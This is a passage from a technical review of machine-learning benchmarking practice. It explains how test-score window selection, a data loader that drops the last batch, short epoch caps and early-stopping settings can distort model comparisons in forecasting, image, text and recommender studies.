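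Nie and colleagues write that they "always choose the best results" from the six windows, but they don't state in the main text or the appendix whether they chose by validation or test score. Choosing by test score would have made PatchTST's lead look smaller, because any luck in the selection would have lowered the baselines' errors but not those of PatchTST, which appeared with two fixed windows, 336 and 512. The problem is greater for later authors who copy those baseline scores and compare them with a model whose window they chose by validation score.

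A rule such as "the best of L = 96, 336 and 512" is ambiguous unless the paper states which score was used to choose the window, and often it is the test score. Sun, Wu and Boning (2025), in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, write that choosing hyperparameters by "peeking" at the test set is common in forecasting, and they do so in their main table to match the literature. They tried three to seven windows for each dataset, ran each model ten times, and found that a small feedforward network had the lowest error in 19 of 28 cases. Its average lead over the strongest competitor, DUET, was about 1%.

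Selecting windows by test score can produce a difference of that size by itself. Suppose a model has a true error of 0.400 with each of five windows, and the particular test period shifts each measured error randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The lowest of the five measured errors will average about 0.395, making the model appear more than 1% better than it is. Sun and colleagues selected windows this way for all their models, so the bias probably cancels in part. It does not cancel when only the proposed model gets a choice of windows, the kind of case in which Fregonara and colleagues saw rankings change most.

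Forecasting data change over time, so a model's score in one validation period may be a poor guide to its performance in the next. Sun and colleagues give the example of choosing an influenza model by its performance in 2020, a highly unusual year, and then using it in 2021. The audit includes a measured example on Exchange, a dataset of daily currency rates. Ait Yahia and colleagues gave a linear model a wider range of regularisation strengths (regularisation keeps weights small to prevent overfitting). Stronger regularisation did better on the validation set, but the test error at a horizon of 720 rose from 0.916 to 1.10.

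Choosing the look-back window by test score hides errors that users will face, because a forecaster in daily use would have to rely on the same misleading validation period. Sun and colleagues recommend a more robust form of validation. The researcher cuts the training data into consecutive blocks, trains on the first and validates on the second, then trains on the first two and validates on the third, and so on. This bases the choice of window on several periods and leaves the test set untouched, but it requires more training runs.

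### One window for all, or one for each model

Researchers disagree about whether every model in a table should have the same look-back length L. The main argument for a fixed window is that all models then receive the same information, so differences in error reflect their designs. The other is that a deployed system may not have a long history to draw on.

Giving every model the same look-back length L does not quite give them equal information. CycleNet stores a cycle for every channel in its weights and uses the position of each window within that cycle, which a model given only the last L values has to infer. The shared models described above also depend on the window to identify a series, while a model trained for one series has that information in its weights.

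The choice of a fixed L also favours some designs over others. When Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned L separately for each model, they selected 96 steps in only 11% of cases for models that treat channels separately, but 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases for models that combine channels. Fixing L = 96 for every model therefore puts the first group at a disadvantage, and fixing L = 720 may do the same to the second.

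The practical argument holds in some applications. A newly installed hourly sensor needs 30 days to collect 720 values, and transformers can need a lot of memory for long windows. The audit cites measurements on Electricity, with both L and H at 720, in which training took 18 gigabytes of memory for PatchTST and 89 megabytes for TimeBase, a tiny linear model. Storage is a weaker reason, because 720 values for all 862 Traffic sensors take up about 2.5 megabytes at four bytes each. An operator with a year of training data already has more history than any of these windows needs. When a real limit exists, it makes sense to state it and apply it to every model. According to Abdelmalak and colleagues, however, researchers usually fix the window at 96 for convenience, to save computation or to follow convention.

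The argument for tuning L is that it is a model hyperparameter, like the number of layers, and in some designs it also determines the size of the layers. *Multi-Order Wavelet Derivative Transform for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes WaveTS, which contains linear layers that expand a sequence of length L to length L + H, so changing L changes the number of weights. The paper reports a 5.1% lower error than previous methods. Changing L alone lowered CycleNet's error by 4% on ETTh1 and 16% on Traffic, so a reader needs to know which L each model used before crediting a 5% gain to a new layer.

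Abdelmalak and colleagues ran the most direct test of tuned look-back windows. They tuned the look-back length L (96, 192, 336, 512 or 720) together with the learning rate, layer sizes and other settings, and selected configurations by validation error. Most scores are averages over five seeds.

Their clearest example compares Crossformer and TimeMixer, two models that combine channels. On Weather at a horizon of 96, Crossformer had a much lower error with a look-back length L of 96, but TimeMixer had the lower error at L = 336. The other hyperparameters were retuned for each L, so unsuitable settings probably did not cause the reversal. Two equally strict papers would therefore have ranked the models differently if one had fixed L at 96 and the other at 336. The reversal concerns one dataset and one horizon. With L tuned and the results averaged over all four horizons, TimeMixer had the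 lower error on Weather, at 0.246 against 0.296.

Tuning also changed the overall ranking from the one that tables with L = 96 tend to show. PatchTST had the best average rank among ten model variants across seven datasets (2.14), while iTransformer averaged 5.86. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested four designs both with channels treated separately and with channels combined. The separate-channel versions won 21 of 28 comparisons on the standard datasets, but the combined-channel versions won 18 of 24 on simulated physical systems whose variables strongly influence one another. The advantage of separate channels therefore probably reflects the standard datasets as much as the models.

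However, their tuned scores are not always the best available. DLinear's average error on Weather was 0.289 after tuning, but the published results that Nie and colleagues used, with L fixed at 336, average 0.246. On ETTh2 the figures were 0.507 and 0.431. Each search had 20 trials to cover five windows and all the other settings, or about four per window if spread evenly, which may be too few. The window that did best on the validation period may also not have been the best on the test period. Some Electricity and Traffic runs exceeded the available memory, so Abdelmalak and colleagues copied tuned results for these from the TimeMixer paper. Even when every model nominally has the same opportunity to tune L, a short search can leave a good baseline with a higher error than its default settings give.

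A fixed L shows which model makes the best use of a given amount of history, while a tuned L shows which model forecasts best when history is plentiful. Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend reporting both, with one table at a common window such as 720 and another at each model's best window among 96, 336 and 720. This requires extra runs but nearly removes the dispute, as long as researchers use the validation set to choose the best window.

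### Autoregression as a baseline

The simplest way to tell whether a new model's gains come from its design or its window is to give the same window to a very simple method, such as autoregression, which predicts a value as a weighted sum of the values before it. The classical version forecasts one step and feeds the result back in to get the next. The version in these benchmarks fits a separate weighted sum for each of the H future steps, so it is a linear regression with L inputs and H outputs.

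Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, showed that several popular linear forecasters are equivalent to ordinary linear regression on slightly extended inputs. A direct formula therefore gives the best weights on the training data, with no epochs, learning rate or early stopping to choose. Solutions from this formula forecast better than the iteratively trained versions in 72% of their test settings.

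Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted such a regression with L = 720, choosing only the strength of regularisation on the validation set. They also scored the seasonal naive forecast, which has no weights and repeats the last daily cycle. Their results at a horizon of 96 are shown here beside two transformers from the PatchTST paper:

| Dataset | Seasonal naive | Linear regression, L = 720 | FEDformer, best of six windows | PatchTST, L = 512 |
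|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.370 |
| Weather | 0.317 | 0.168 | 0.238 | 0.149 |
| Electricity | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 0.129 |
| Traffic | 1.217 | 0.385 | 0.576 | 0.360 |

The columns come from two papers with separate test code, so differences of a few thousandths, such as those on ETTh1, are not meaningful, but the larger ones are. On Traffic, PatchTST's error is 37% below FEDformer's but only 6% below the linear regression's. On Electricity, the gaps are 31% and 3%. A paper that compared PatchTST only with FEDformer would rank the two correctly but greatly overstate how much the new architecture adds to a long window.

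PatchTST's advantage over the regression is still substantial on Weather, at 11%, even though the regression received more history. Linear regression is not always a good baseline, however. On Exchange, repeating the last known value had a lower error than the regression, at 0.081 against 0.084 for a horizon of 96 steps and 0.810 against 0.916 for 720. A table that includes both the regression and a naive forecast has a suitable baseline in either case, and neither takes much computing time.

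### A test loader that drops the last batch

Copied forecasting scores may leave out some test windows, and changing the look-back length does not correct this. Testing software feeds windows to the model in groups called batches, and the code published with Informer contained a setting, drop_last=True, that discards the final batch if it is not full. Many later projects built on that code and inherited the setting.

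The number of lost windows depends on the batch size. ETTh1 has a four-month test period of about 2,880 hourly steps, which gives 2,161 test windows at a horizon of 720. The loader drops 17 of them with a batch size of 32, and 113, or 5%, with a batch size of 256. If the windows are loaded in time order, the dropped ones are always the latest, which are furthest from the training data and may be the hardest to forecast. Two models with different batch sizes are then tested on different data, although the table lists a single dataset. The lost share is tiny on large datasets.

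The repository for FITS, a small frequency-based model, documented the fault of dropping the last batch during evaluation, as did the TFB forecasting benchmark. In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked sixteen repositories for it. Nine evaluated every window, including those of DLinear, SparseTSF, CycleNet and PhaseFormer. Five still dropped the last batch by default: FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. The RLinear repository did too, but its last update predates the discovery of the fault. S-Mamba uses the same setting with a batch size of one, so it loses no windows. The xPatch developers say they keep the setting to match published baselines, and they provide separate results without it.

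The fault persists because correcting the data loader for a new model while copying the baselines' old scores makes the comparison inconsistent. Leaving the fault in place keeps the table consistent but wrong. Rerunning the baselines with the corrected loader avoids both problems.

SparseTSF's results on ETTh1 suggest that copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper can change the ranking. The SparseTSF paper, which used the faulty protocol, reports an average error of 0.394 at L = 720. The PhaseFormer paper, whose current code evaluates every window, reran SparseTSF at the same L and got 0.406. Other details may differ between the two runs, so the loader may not explain the whole gap of 0.012. In the PhaseFormer paper's table, the three best models on ETTh1 are PhaseFormer at 0.403, TimeBase at 0.404 and SparseTSF at 0.406. With the copied score of 0.394, SparseTSF would have ranked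 first instead of third.

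## Epoch caps that stop some models too soon

A baseline that receives the whole document or a long look-back window can still score low if its training ends too early. Many papers train every model with the same epoch cap, which is fair only if every model has stopped improving by the time it reaches the cap.

### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve shows a model's score after each epoch. It usually rises quickly and then flattens as the model approaches the best score it can reach with its settings. A simple formula for such a curve is:

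**Score after E epochs = final score − starting gap × e^(−E/τ)**

Here τ (tau) measures how slowly the model learns. Every τ epochs, the gap to the final score shrinks to about 37% of its previous size. Real learning curves are bumpier and some turn downwards, but the formula illustrates how an epoch cap can determine which model scores higher.

Suppose model A starts at 60, ends at 80 and has τ = 10, while model B starts at 53, ends at 83 and has τ = 30.

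| Epoch cap (invented figures) | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, fast learner | 77.3 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Model B, slow learner | 67.6 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 83.0 |

The curves cross at about epoch 69. With a cap of 50, A wins by about 2.5 points, and with a cap of 200, B wins by 3. A team usually chooses a cap while developing its own model, so the cap tends to be long enough for that model. If A is the proposed model, its team has little reason to train past epoch 50, where A has levelled off, and will report a gain over B that another 50 epochs would have reversed.

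In *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification*, Angelakis (2026) found that two models swapped ranks when the epoch cap rose from 23 to 47. The study trained six small image classifiers on ten medical datasets, with 50 training images per class and five seeds, for a total of 300 runs of 47 epochs each. Angelakis took the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best validation score up to epoch 23, then the best one up to epoch 47, and scored both on the test set. Compact-TransMIL led ZACH-Linear, one of the paper's main models, by 53.3 to 52.2 in macro-F1 with the shorter cap, but ZACH-Linear led by 57.8 to 57.5 with the longer one.

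The new lead does not hold in every seed, and Compact-TransMIL is ahead by 57.3 to 56.1 when the weights come from epoch 47 instead of the best checkpoint. The evidence that 23 epochs were too few is much stronger. The longer cap raised the test score in 239 of the 300 runs, left it unchanged in 38 and lowered it in 23, with an average gain of 5.4 points. In 263 runs the best checkpoint came after epoch 23, so a table made at that point would have ranked mostly models that had not yet reached their best checkpoint.

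Something similar happened on ImageNet when Wightman and colleagues trained other networks with the three recipes they had developed for ResNet-50. ViT-S is the transformer called DeiT-S in the earlier comparison.

| Recipe | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 78.1% | 73.8% |
| 300 epochs | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| 600 epochs | 80.4% | 80.6% |

The transformer trails by 4.3 points under the shortest recipe and leads by 0.2 under the longest. Seed-to-seed variation could explain the 0.2-point lead, but not the closing of the 4.3-point gap. The extra epochs may not fully explain why the gap closed, since the 100-epoch recipe also uses smaller training images and fewer techniques against overfitting.

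### An epoch is not a fixed amount of training

An epoch cap is an awkward unit because the training that one epoch provides depends on the dataset and on the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each change to its weights:

**Weight updates = epochs × training examples ÷ batch size**

The standard ResNet-50 recipe trains for 90 epochs with 256 images per batch, which gives about 450,000 updates. The 600-epoch recipe of Wightman and colleagues uses batches of 2,048 images and makes about 375,000 updates, so it trains for almost seven times as many epochs but with fewer updates. Neither count is a complete measure of training length, because an update based on 2,048 images is less noisy than one based on 256.

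Dataset size also affects how many epochs a model needs. BERT's developers had suggested that a few epochs of fine-tuning were enough. But when Adhikari and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Reuters newswire collection, it had a lower F1 after four epochs than logistic regression, which scored 77.0 on the validation set. After 30 epochs, the smaller version of BERT reached 90.5. The team chose 20 epochs for a collection of academic papers and 4 for the IMDB film reviews.

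The formula helps explain the pattern. Reuters has 10,789 documents in total, and the IMDB training set has about 108,500. With 16 documents per batch, four epochs provide at most 2,700 updates on Reuters but about 27,000 on IMDB. Thirty epochs on Reuters provide up to about 20,000, much closer to the IMDB figure. Giving BERT the same four epochs on every dataset would therefore undertrain it most on the smallest ones, where simple models are already hard to beat.

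### A recommender benchmark with a 100-epoch cap

Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, tested how a shared epoch cap had affected a published set of results. The results came from HuggingBench, a 2025 benchmark for recommending items on Hugging Face, a website where people share machine-learning models, datasets and small applications. It contains about 1.07 million likes from 38,624 users for 25,080 items. A recommender trains on 60% of each user's likes and then ranks the items for that user. The main score, Recall@10, is the share of a user's test likes that appear among the ten highest-ranked items.

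HuggingBench trained each neural recommender for at most 100 epochs, checking validation performance every three epochs and stopping early after five checks without improvement. Early stopping makes the cap irrelevant only if it ends the run first.

Some of the recommenders also use a knowledge graph, a network of facts about the items, such as which model is a fine-tuned version of which other model. Podstawski found that three of the benchmark's four graphs attached facts to the wrong items, and ran the recommenders on both the released and the corrected versions. There were 29 settings, each a combination of method and graph. Podstawski trained each setting with three seeds and chose its configuration by validation score.

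Eight settings hit the cap before early stopping with the first seed, eight with the second and seven with the third, for a total of 23 truncated runs. Podstawski then raised the cap from 100 to 500 epochs and left the stopping rule unchanged. The software also recorded the best result up to epoch 100 within each run, so random variation between runs did not affect the comparison of the two caps. Of the 23 truncated runs, 21 improved, with best epochs between 105 and 354, so a cap of 110 or 120 would have been too low for many of them.

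These are the ten settings that hit the cap with at least one seed. The scores are averages over all three seeds:

| Method and graph | Seeds that hit the cap | Recall@10, cap 100 | Recall@10, cap 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN (no graph of facts) | 3 | 0.1297 | 0.1362 |
| DSL (no graph of facts) | 3 | 0.1433 | 0.1456 |
| LightGCL (no graph of facts) | 1 | 0.1401 | 0.1400 |
| KGIN, 1-hop graph, released | 1 | 0.1169 | 0.1171 |
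| KGRec, 1-hop graph, released | 3 | 0.0845 | 0.1107 |
| KGRec, 1-hop graph, corrected | 2 | 0.1457 | 0.1481 |
| KGRec, 2-hop graph, released | 2 | 0.0937 | 0.0969 |
| KGRec, 2-hop graph, corrected | 2 | 0.1479 | 0.1493 |
| KGRec, publisher graph, released | 3 | 0.0943 | 0.1054 |
| KGRec, publisher graph, corrected | 3 | 0.1204 | 0.1379 |

The gains varied widely. KGRec on the released 1-hop graph improved by 31% and LightGCN by 5%, while LightGCL and KGIN barely changed. Papers on new recommenders often use LightGCN as a baseline, and the 100-epoch cap could account for the whole lead of a new method that beat it by 5%.

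The short cap also distorted the estimate of how much harm the wrong facts did. For KGRec on the 1-hop graph, correcting the facts raised Recall@10 by 0.061 under the short cap but by only 0.037 under the long one. The model learned more slowly from wrong facts, so the short cap exaggerated the damage. This effect depends on the model's depth. With three layers, the longer cap reduced the benefit of the correction in every seed. With two layers, it increased the benefit in two of the three seeds, because the runs on the uncorrected graph had already stopped by themselves. The corrected graph was better in every case.

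Changing the cap left most conclusions about which method is better unchanged. Podstawski compared 36 pairs of settings under the two caps. One pair changed order in all three seeds, 28 kept their order in all three, and the other seven gave inconsistent results across seeds. In the table's averages, LightGCN is ahead of KGRec with the corrected publisher graph under the short cap (0.1297 against 0.1204) and slightly behind it under the long one (0.1362 against 0.1379).

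The best methods kept their rank because most of the truncated runs were of weaker methods. The strongest neural recommender, KGCL with the corrected publisher graph, stopped before epoch 100 and scored 0.1604. EASE, a linear model, scored 0.1684 and has no epochs because a direct formula gives its weights. A 5% error in LightGCN's score matters little when the leader is 24% ahead, but it could easily matter in a paper that claims a 3% gain over LightGCN.

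### Learning rates and schedules

A model with a small learning rate changes its weights less at each update, so it needs more epochs to reach the same point. A short cap therefore favours large learning rates, even when the search also tries small ones. Podstawski saw this with KGCL. With a cap of 100 epochs, the default learning rate scored best on validation in every seed. With 500 epochs, a smaller rate of 0.0001 combined with a deeper network scored best, and Recall@10 rose from 0.1604 to 0.1619. The gain is small, but it shows that the cap had determined which settings the search selected.

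For LightGCL, the default learning rate of 0.001 remained best even with 500 epochs. At a rate of 0.00001, the model was still improving when training ended, with its best epoch at 498 or later, so 500 epochs were too few to judge that rate. A paper using this cap could truthfully report a search over three learning rates even though only two had a chance of being selected.

Many recipes also lower the learning rate during training, often with a cosine schedule that starts high and falls smoothly to nearly zero at the last epoch. High rates help a model progress quickly at first, and low rates let it settle. Because the schedule ends at the cap, the first 100 epochs of a 300-epoch run differ from a full 100-epoch run. At epoch 100 of the longer run, the learning rate is still high and the model has not settled. In Wightman and colleagues' 100-seed experiment, accuracies at epoch 100 of a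 300-epoch run differed by as much as ten points between seeds, but the finished models were all within half a point of one another.

To test a baseline at a different epoch cap, a researcher therefore has to retrain it with a learning-rate schedule of matching length. Cutting the cap without shortening the schedule ends the run while the learning rate is still high, and the score can be much lower than with a schedule that fits the cap. Angelakis could get results for two caps from one run because that study kept the learning rate constant.

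The effect of other settings can also depend on the epoch cap. Stochastic depth randomly skips some of a network's layers during training, which counters overfitting but slows learning. Wightman and colleagues found that a small amount of it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.9% to 80.4% in their 600-epoch recipe but lowered it from 78.1% to 77.6% in their 100-epoch recipe. A baseline with settings tuned for 600 epochs can therefore do worse than it should in a 100-epoch comparison, even if every model trains for the same 100 epochs.

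### Caps and claims about kinds of models

An epoch cap changed a conclusion in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026), whereas the HuggingBench cap mostly changed scores. The paper compared ways to decide whether a line on a shop receipt belongs to a category such as milk, when the data includes decoys such as coconut milk. The models included logistic regressions on words or characters, a small convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. The dataset is synthetic and has six categories, each split randomly five times, which gives 30 comparisons between any two models.

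An earlier version of the study trained the CNN and LSTM for 8 epochs and let every other model run until it converged, meaning until further training brought no real improvement. Beskorovainyi later tested four training budgets for the two networks. The table shows the average F1:

| Training budget | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 epochs | 0.946 | 0.942 |
| 40 epochs | 0.962 | 0.957 |
| Until training loss levels off | 0.962 | 0.957 |
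| Best validation epoch of 40 | 0.955 | 0.949 |

In the third row, a run ended when the training loss (the error on the training examples) had stopped falling for ten epochs. Under this rule, the CNN needed a median of 54 epochs and the LSTM 36, so a cap of 8 had cut off most of their training. Scores in the last row are probably lower because that budget held back a fifth of an already small training set for validation.

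The logistic regressions on words scored between 0.965 and 0.967. After 8 epochs, the CNN and LSTM were behind every other model in every category, and a reader would have concluded that networks sensitive to word order are worse at this task. After enough training, the CNN was on average at most half a point behind the word-based regressions and won 10 to 12 of the 30 comparisons against each of them. Beskorovainyi then concluded only that these small networks gain nothing here, not that they do worse. A logistic regression on groups of characters stayed first, at 0.997.

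The short cap put the neural networks at a disadvantage against the light classifiers that Beskorovainyi's own pipeline relies on. A short cap also hurt DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, though less. It scored 0.989 after three epochs of fine-tuning, a common recipe, and 0.993 when trained until its training loss levelled off, which took a median of 22 epochs. The longer-trained version beat the three-epoch version in 21 of 30 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 7. It still scored slightly below the character-based regression.

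*Who Called?* (Basha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 24 methods for identifying which bird made a call in recordings of three or four zebra finches. It trained most of the neural models for only 8 epochs, because each had to run on many combinations of test and seed, but trained one baseline, SELDnet, for up to 60. Learning curves showed that CST-former, a transformer, had not levelled off by epoch 8 in one of the tests.

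Basha and colleagues then retrained CST-former and a model built on the speech recogniser Whisper for 60 epochs. They also retrained ACCDOA, one of the strongest models, so that the weak models were not the only ones to get extra epochs. The accuracies below come from the test where the caller is a bird whose calls were not in the training data. Random guessing scores 27.0%.

| Model | Original cap | 60 epochs |
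|---|---|---|
| CST-former | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Whisper-based model | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| ACCDOA | 55.4% | 56.7% |

When Basha and colleagues retrained CST-former for 60 epochs, its best epochs fell between 23 and 55, so the original cap had clearly held it back. It still scored below chance and 37 points behind ACCDOA. The retraining did not change the benchmark's main finding, that models which use a sound's location can handle an unfamiliar bird, while models that recognise familiar voices cannot. The ranking among the strongest models is less certain, because the other models were not retrained for 60 epochs and the statistical tests could not distinguish the leading models.

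### BERT and ResNet-50 as undertrained baselines

Undertraining has also affected two of the most widely used baselines in the field. Before anyone fine-tunes BERT, it learns from a large body of unlabelled text, a stage known as pretraining. In 2019 several new designs beat it, among them XLNet, which changed the pretraining task. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture, improved its pretraining recipe and trained it for longer. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, next to the number of text sequences each model processed, which is the number of updates times the batch size:

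| Model | Pretraining text | Sequences processed | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | books and Wikipedia | 0.26 billion | 86.6% |
| XLNet | books and Wikipedia | 0.26 billion | 88.4% |
| XLNet | more text | 1.0 billion | 89.8% |
| RoBERTa | books and Wikipedia | 0.8 billion | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa | more text | 0.8 billion | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa | more text | 4.1 billion | 90.2% |

XLNet's published lead over BERT was as much as 3.2 points, and BERT's architecture closed the whole gap with a better recipe and more training. The last two rows differ only in the number of updates, so longer training accounts for the 0.9 points between them. Most of the improvement over the original BERT, 2.4 points, came in the first RoBERTa row, which used three times as many sequences but also changed the batch size, the learning rate and parts of the pretraining task. Liu and colleagues concluded that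 BERT had been "significantly undertrained". They added that the rival methods might also improve with more tuning, so their table does not prove that BERT's design is better than XLNet's.

Extra epochs also explain only part of ResNet-50's improvement. The standard version that many later papers cite trained for 90 epochs and reaches 76.1% on ImageNet. Wightman and colleagues added 4.3 points, nearly half of them with a recipe of only 100 epochs. Their 300-epoch recipe reached 79.8%, while an earlier paper's recipe of the same length reached only 78.4%. Bello and colleagues had already found that a longer schedule alone made a ResNet slightly worse.

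### What a longer cap cannot fix

Some models get worse with longer training because they start to memorise their training examples. Under the recipes of Wightman and colleagues, the image classifier EfficientNet-B4 scored 82.4% after 300 epochs and 81.6% after 600. They had tuned both recipes for ResNet-50, and they note that other networks, especially larger ones, need stronger measures against overfitting. Raising the epoch cap for an EfficientNet-B4 baseline without changing its other settings would make the comparison less fair.

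Keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score limits the harm from training too long, since a model can fall back on an earlier epoch. But the epoch that is best on the validation set may not be best on the test set, which explains how 23 of Angelakis's 300 runs lost test score under the longer cap. An average score can also rise while the model finds fewer cases of one class. On a set of breast images, the longer cap raised ZACH-Linear's macro-F1 from 56.5 to 59.8, but the share of malignant cases it found fell from 56.2% to 48.1%.

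Training for more epochs doesn't help a model whose design rules out the right answer. SELDnet, the birdsong baseline with the longest training, has one output for each bird in its training data, so it cannot identify any other bird. In new recordings, it identified 81.8% of callers it had trained on and 0% of those it had not. The Whisper-based model did no better with ten times as many epochs, which suggests that too little training was not its problem either.

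Available computing power also limits how many epochs a model can train for. Adhikari and colleagues trained BERT on their largest dataset, more than a million Yelp reviews, for a single epoch because they lacked the resources for more. Liu and colleagues needed 1,024 GPUs for about a day for RoBERTa's shortest run, and a run with five times as many updates would take about five days on the same machines. Few teams could repeat that for a baseline. With early stopping, a high cap adds less computation than it might seem to, because models that converge early still stop early and only the slow ones use the extra epochs. Even so, in Podstawski's audit, a full search for KGRec on one of the larger graphs took more than a day on one GPU with the 500-epoch cap.

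### Fixed cost or convergence

Choosing an epoch cap means choosing between two legitimate questions. One is which model is best for a given amount of computing, which matters to a company that retrains its recommender every night or a hospital without GPUs. The other is which model is best once each has trained until it stops improving, which is usually the relevant question when a paper claims that a new architecture is better. In the invented example at the start of this section, A is the better choice for someone who can train for only 50 epochs, and B for someone who can train for 200. A paper is misleading if it compares the models at 50 epochs and then claims that A has the better design.

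Equal epochs are a poor way to fix the cost, because an epoch takes much longer for some models than for others. Wightman and colleagues report training times from which the cost in GPU-hours (hours multiplied by the number of GPUs) follows:

| Run | GPU-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 60 | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50, 300 epochs | 220 | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4, 100 epochs | 256 | 81.2% |

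At 100 epochs each, EfficientNet-B4 leads by 3.1 points but uses more than four times as much computing. With roughly equal computing, its lead is 1.4 points. GPU-hours are only a rough measure of computing, since they also depend on how fast a machine can load images, but they are closer than epochs to what a user pays. A comparison at fixed GPU-hours should also let each model use settings that suit that limit, because the best learning rate and schedule for 60 GPU-hours may differ from the best for 440.

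The two questions can have different answers on the same data. In the product-name study, the CNN roughly matched the word-based regressions once it had converged, but it took 212 times as long to train as the fastest of them, about 2.6 seconds compared with 0.012. A few seconds may not matter to a statistical office that trains one model per category, and a low F1 from an 8-epoch cap would have been a poor reason to reject the network. In HuggingBench, both questions have the same answer. EASE scores higher than LightGCN under either cap, and it takes about four minutes to fit on an ordinary eight-core processor, while one LightGCN configuration takes about 25 minutes on a GPU for its 100 epochs.

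A paper that claims its design is better needs evidence that the epoch cap did not decide the result. The simplest evidence is the epoch at which each model reached its best validation score. Podstawski recommends a convergence check whenever that epoch falls at the cap. If the learning rate does not depend on the cap, one long run per model can show both when the model peaks and how it would have scored under a shorter cap, as in Angelakis's study. With a cosine schedule, the learning rate depends on the cap, so each cap needs its own run.

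## Early-stopping rules

A high epoch cap helps a slow model only if its run lasts long enough to use the extra epochs, and early stopping often ends the run well before the cap. Papers commonly describe the stopping rule in a few words, such as "early stopping with patience 10", and omit several choices that can change which model scores higher.

### The rule step by step

A complete rule consists of a monitored score, an epoch cap and three numbers: k, the epochs between checks; P, the patience; and δ (delta), the smallest improvement that counts. If a higher score is better, training runs like this:

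1. Train for k epochs, then compute the monitored score on the validation set.
2. If this is the first check, or the score is at least δ above the best so far, record it as the new best, save a copy of the weights and set the failure count to zero.
3. Otherwise, add one to the failure count.
4. If the failure count has reached P or the run has reached the cap, stop. If not, return to step 1.
5. Restore the saved weights and score them on the test set.

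Each check compares the current score with the best so far, so a model that gains less than δ per check can keep training as long as its gains add up to δ within P checks. With δ = 0, researchers also have to specify how ties are treated. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) count a tie as a failure in *Don't stop me now*. They point out that when patience equals the epoch cap, the model always trains to the cap and keeps its best checkpoint.

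Patience is measured in checks, so a patience of P with a check every k epochs allows k × P epochs without improvement before training stops. The HuggingBench recommenders had a patience of 5 and a check every three epochs, so the wait was 15 epochs. With a check after every epoch, the same patience would give a wait of 5 epochs. If a paper reports only the patience, readers can't tell how many epochs the wait was.

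### One noisy curve and two patience values

Suppose a network has the following validation accuracies, with one check per epoch and δ = 0.2 points:

| Check (invented figures) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 70.0 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

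After check 13 the accuracy drifts down and reaches 78.4 at check 23.

With patience 3, training stops after check 7 because checks 5, 6 and 7 all fail to beat the 77.0 of check 4, and the software restores the weights from check 4. With patience 10, training continues past the plateau. Check 8 is only 0.1 above the best, too little to count as an improvement, but check 10 is 0.4 above and resets the count of failed checks. Accuracy peaks at 79.3 at check 13, and training stops after check 23. Patience 6 would have been enough to get past the plateau, but patience 5 would have stopped the run at check 9.

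Suppose a rival network learns smoothly and levels off at 78.5 under either rule. If test accuracy matches validation accuracy, the rival wins by 1.5 points with patience 3 and loses by 0.8 with patience 10, even though each comparison applies the same rule to both models.

Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, plotted the validation error of a small network that classifies types of glass. The curve had 16 local minima before serious overfitting began at about epoch 400. It had a deep local minimum at epoch 45, but the lowest error came at epoch 205 and was 1.1% lower. Training to epoch 400 to find that error took about seven times as long as stopping soon after epoch 45.

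A falling learning rate can end a plateau in validation performance, so under a cosine schedule a short patience may stop a run before its late improvement.

### How one rule can favour one model

Short patience most hurts models that learn slowly or have noisy curves. How long a run lasts also depends on the seed. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) trained two image classifiers to recognise brain tumours on MRI scans, with patience 5, a cap of 30 epochs and five seeds. The best epochs of the ResNet-50 runs were 7, 7, 8, 9 and 24. The length of the run hardly affected test accuracy, which was 96.5% for the run that peaked at epoch 24 and 96.4% and 96.7% for the two that peaked at epoch 7. The networks were pretrained and Sharma updated only their upper layers, so they may have had little left to learn.

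#### The monitored score

An early-stopping rule may monitor a different score from the one the paper reports. Many teams stop on validation loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the correct label. A few confident mistakes can raise the loss while accuracy or F1 is still improving, so the epoch with the lowest loss is often not the one with the highest accuracy or F1.

*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares stopping metrics for classifiers that sort images of breast tissue into benign, atypical and malignant subtypes. On a public dataset's official split, stopping on validation F1 instead of validation loss raised the F1 for atypical slides by 0.15. The AUC changed by 0.03, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen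 atypical slide above a randomly chosen slide of another kind, so it does not depend on the classification threshold.

The classifiers stopped on F1 labelled 10 percentage points more of the slides as atypical than those stopped on loss, which raised their F1. A paper that stopped its own model on F1 and its baseline on loss could therefore report an F1 gain of 0.15 for a model that is hardly better at telling the slides apart. When Hernandez and colleagues used repeated cross-validation, which rotates the data through the test set, stopping on F1 instead of loss barely changed F1 (−0.01).

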